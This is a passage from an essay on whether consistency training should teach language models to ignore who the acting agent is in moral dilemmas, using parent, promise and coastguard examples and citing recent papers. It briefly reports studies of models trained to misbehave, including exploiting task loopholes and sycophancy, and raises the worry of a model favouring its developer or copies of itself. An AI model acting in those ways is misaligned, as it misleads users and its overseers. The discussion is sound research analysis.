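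### Training a model to ignore who is acting

Badly chosen pairs make a test score misleading, and training a model on them can change its moral outlook. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts, often without anyone supplying the correct answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as teaching a model to be invariant to "certain irrelevant cues". If a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and adds "I think it's 14", the answer should still be 7, because the user's opinion is clearly irrelevant. In ethics, somebody has to decide which cues are irrelevant, and that can be a moral decision.

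Imagine that a developer adds the agent's identity to the list. The training pairs put Mara at the helm in one version and Ivo in the other, and the girl is Mara's daughter in both. A simple penalty for inconsistency would be

$$(p_{\text{Mara}} - p_{\text{Ivo}})^2$$

where each p is the probability that the model sends that person to the girl. The penalty disappears whenever the two probabilities are equal, whatever they are, so other parts of the training determine which verdict wins.

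One possibility is to take a majority vote. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model towards its most common answer across several versions of a prompt, which improved both agreement and accuracy on tasks where the versions were equivalent. But suppose one version puts Mara at the helm and four others each put an unrelated person there, and the model at first sends Mara to her daughter and everyone else to the strangers. The strangers win by four votes to one, and the model learns that Mara should leave her daughter. If three versions had Mara at the helm and one had Ivo, the girl would win by three votes to one, and the model would learn that Ivo should let two people drown to save somebody else's child.

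The lessons are opposite, but both are agent-neutral because they give everybody at the helm the same aim. A model can avoid the penalty on every agent swap only if its verdicts never depend on the agent's relationship to the other people in the case. Such a model could not apply the rule that parents should save their own children, because its verdict for Mara differs from its verdict for Ivo.

The training would affect promises as well as kinship. Ann promised Ben a lift to the station and Carl did not, so exchanging Ann and Carl is an agent swap. A model trained to ignore the exchange would learn that Ann has no more reason than Carl to drive Ben, and it would be hard to say that such a model understood promising. The model could still enforce Nora's constraint, because the constraint applies to anyone who takes her place and the answer would stay the same after a swap. The training would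 therefore make the model agent-neutral about ties, but not necessarily consequentialist.

Some evidence from a related area suggests that asking for too much sameness does harm. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents 16,000 questions about social groups. In half of them the right answer distinguishes between the groups (for example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews), and in the other half it does not. Adding instructions to be unbiased, of a kind that developers use to reduce prejudice, made the three models tested worse at recognising legitimate differences in nearly every comparison. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was.

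These were instructions, not training, and the models date from 2024. But the instructions were written as if group membership never matters, which is the same kind of mistake as penalising agent swaps. The opposite prompts, which encouraged the models to notice differences, made them better at spotting real ones but worse at treating groups alike when there was no relevant difference.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may be able to identify the relevant differences but still fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. It proposes having the model identify the differences that matter before it makes a decision. Across four sets of questions and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision straight away. A similar method might help with dilemmas. If a model first listed the agent's ties and then decided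 how much weight to give them, an evaluator could see whether it had missed a tie or had listed it and given it little weight.

Consistency training can have side effects even when the developer has chosen the pairs well. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task. But it usually made sycophancy worse, and depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of the runs reduced it. They suggest that agreement tends to reinforce a fault that is already stable. If so, training on well-chosen voice changes could make a model that nearly always sides with the narrator do so even more reliably.

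There is a serious case for wanting a model to ignore agent swaps. If act consequentialism is true and the possible results are the same, Mara and Ivo ought to make the same choice, and a model that advises them differently gives one of them bad advice. Public roles provide an argument that does not depend on consequentialism. A system that dispatches rescue craft for the coastguard should not send one to the wrong boat because the officer on duty has a cousin aboard. A model that has learned to give special weight to an agent's own ties might also favor its developer, or other copies of itself, when it ought to be impartial.

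The argument about public roles is convincing, but it supports a rule for dispatchers, not a general view about parents. A model can learn that the officer on duty must ignore family ties and still recognise Mara's tie when she is in her own craft. The worry about AI systems favouring their own kind is also reasonable, but a developer can address it by training the model on cases in which an AI system is the agent, without teaching it that Ann's promise makes no difference to Ann. The consequentialist argument supports training across swaps if consequentialism is true, but the people who disagree about Mara dispute exactly that. Even a consequentialist would have to exclude swaps in which the new agent knows less or is less likely to succeed.

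Developers can train for consistency without settling that dispute. The penalty that Pres and colleagues propose has the same if-then form as a consistency check, so it applies only to prompts that are related in a specified way. A developer who specifies uniform renaming can therefore train a model to treat Mara and Lena alike without specifying how it should treat Mara and Ivo. A developer who wants the model to be agent-neutral can add examples in which Mara leaves her daughter to help the strangers, and say publicly that the company has chosen this moral position.
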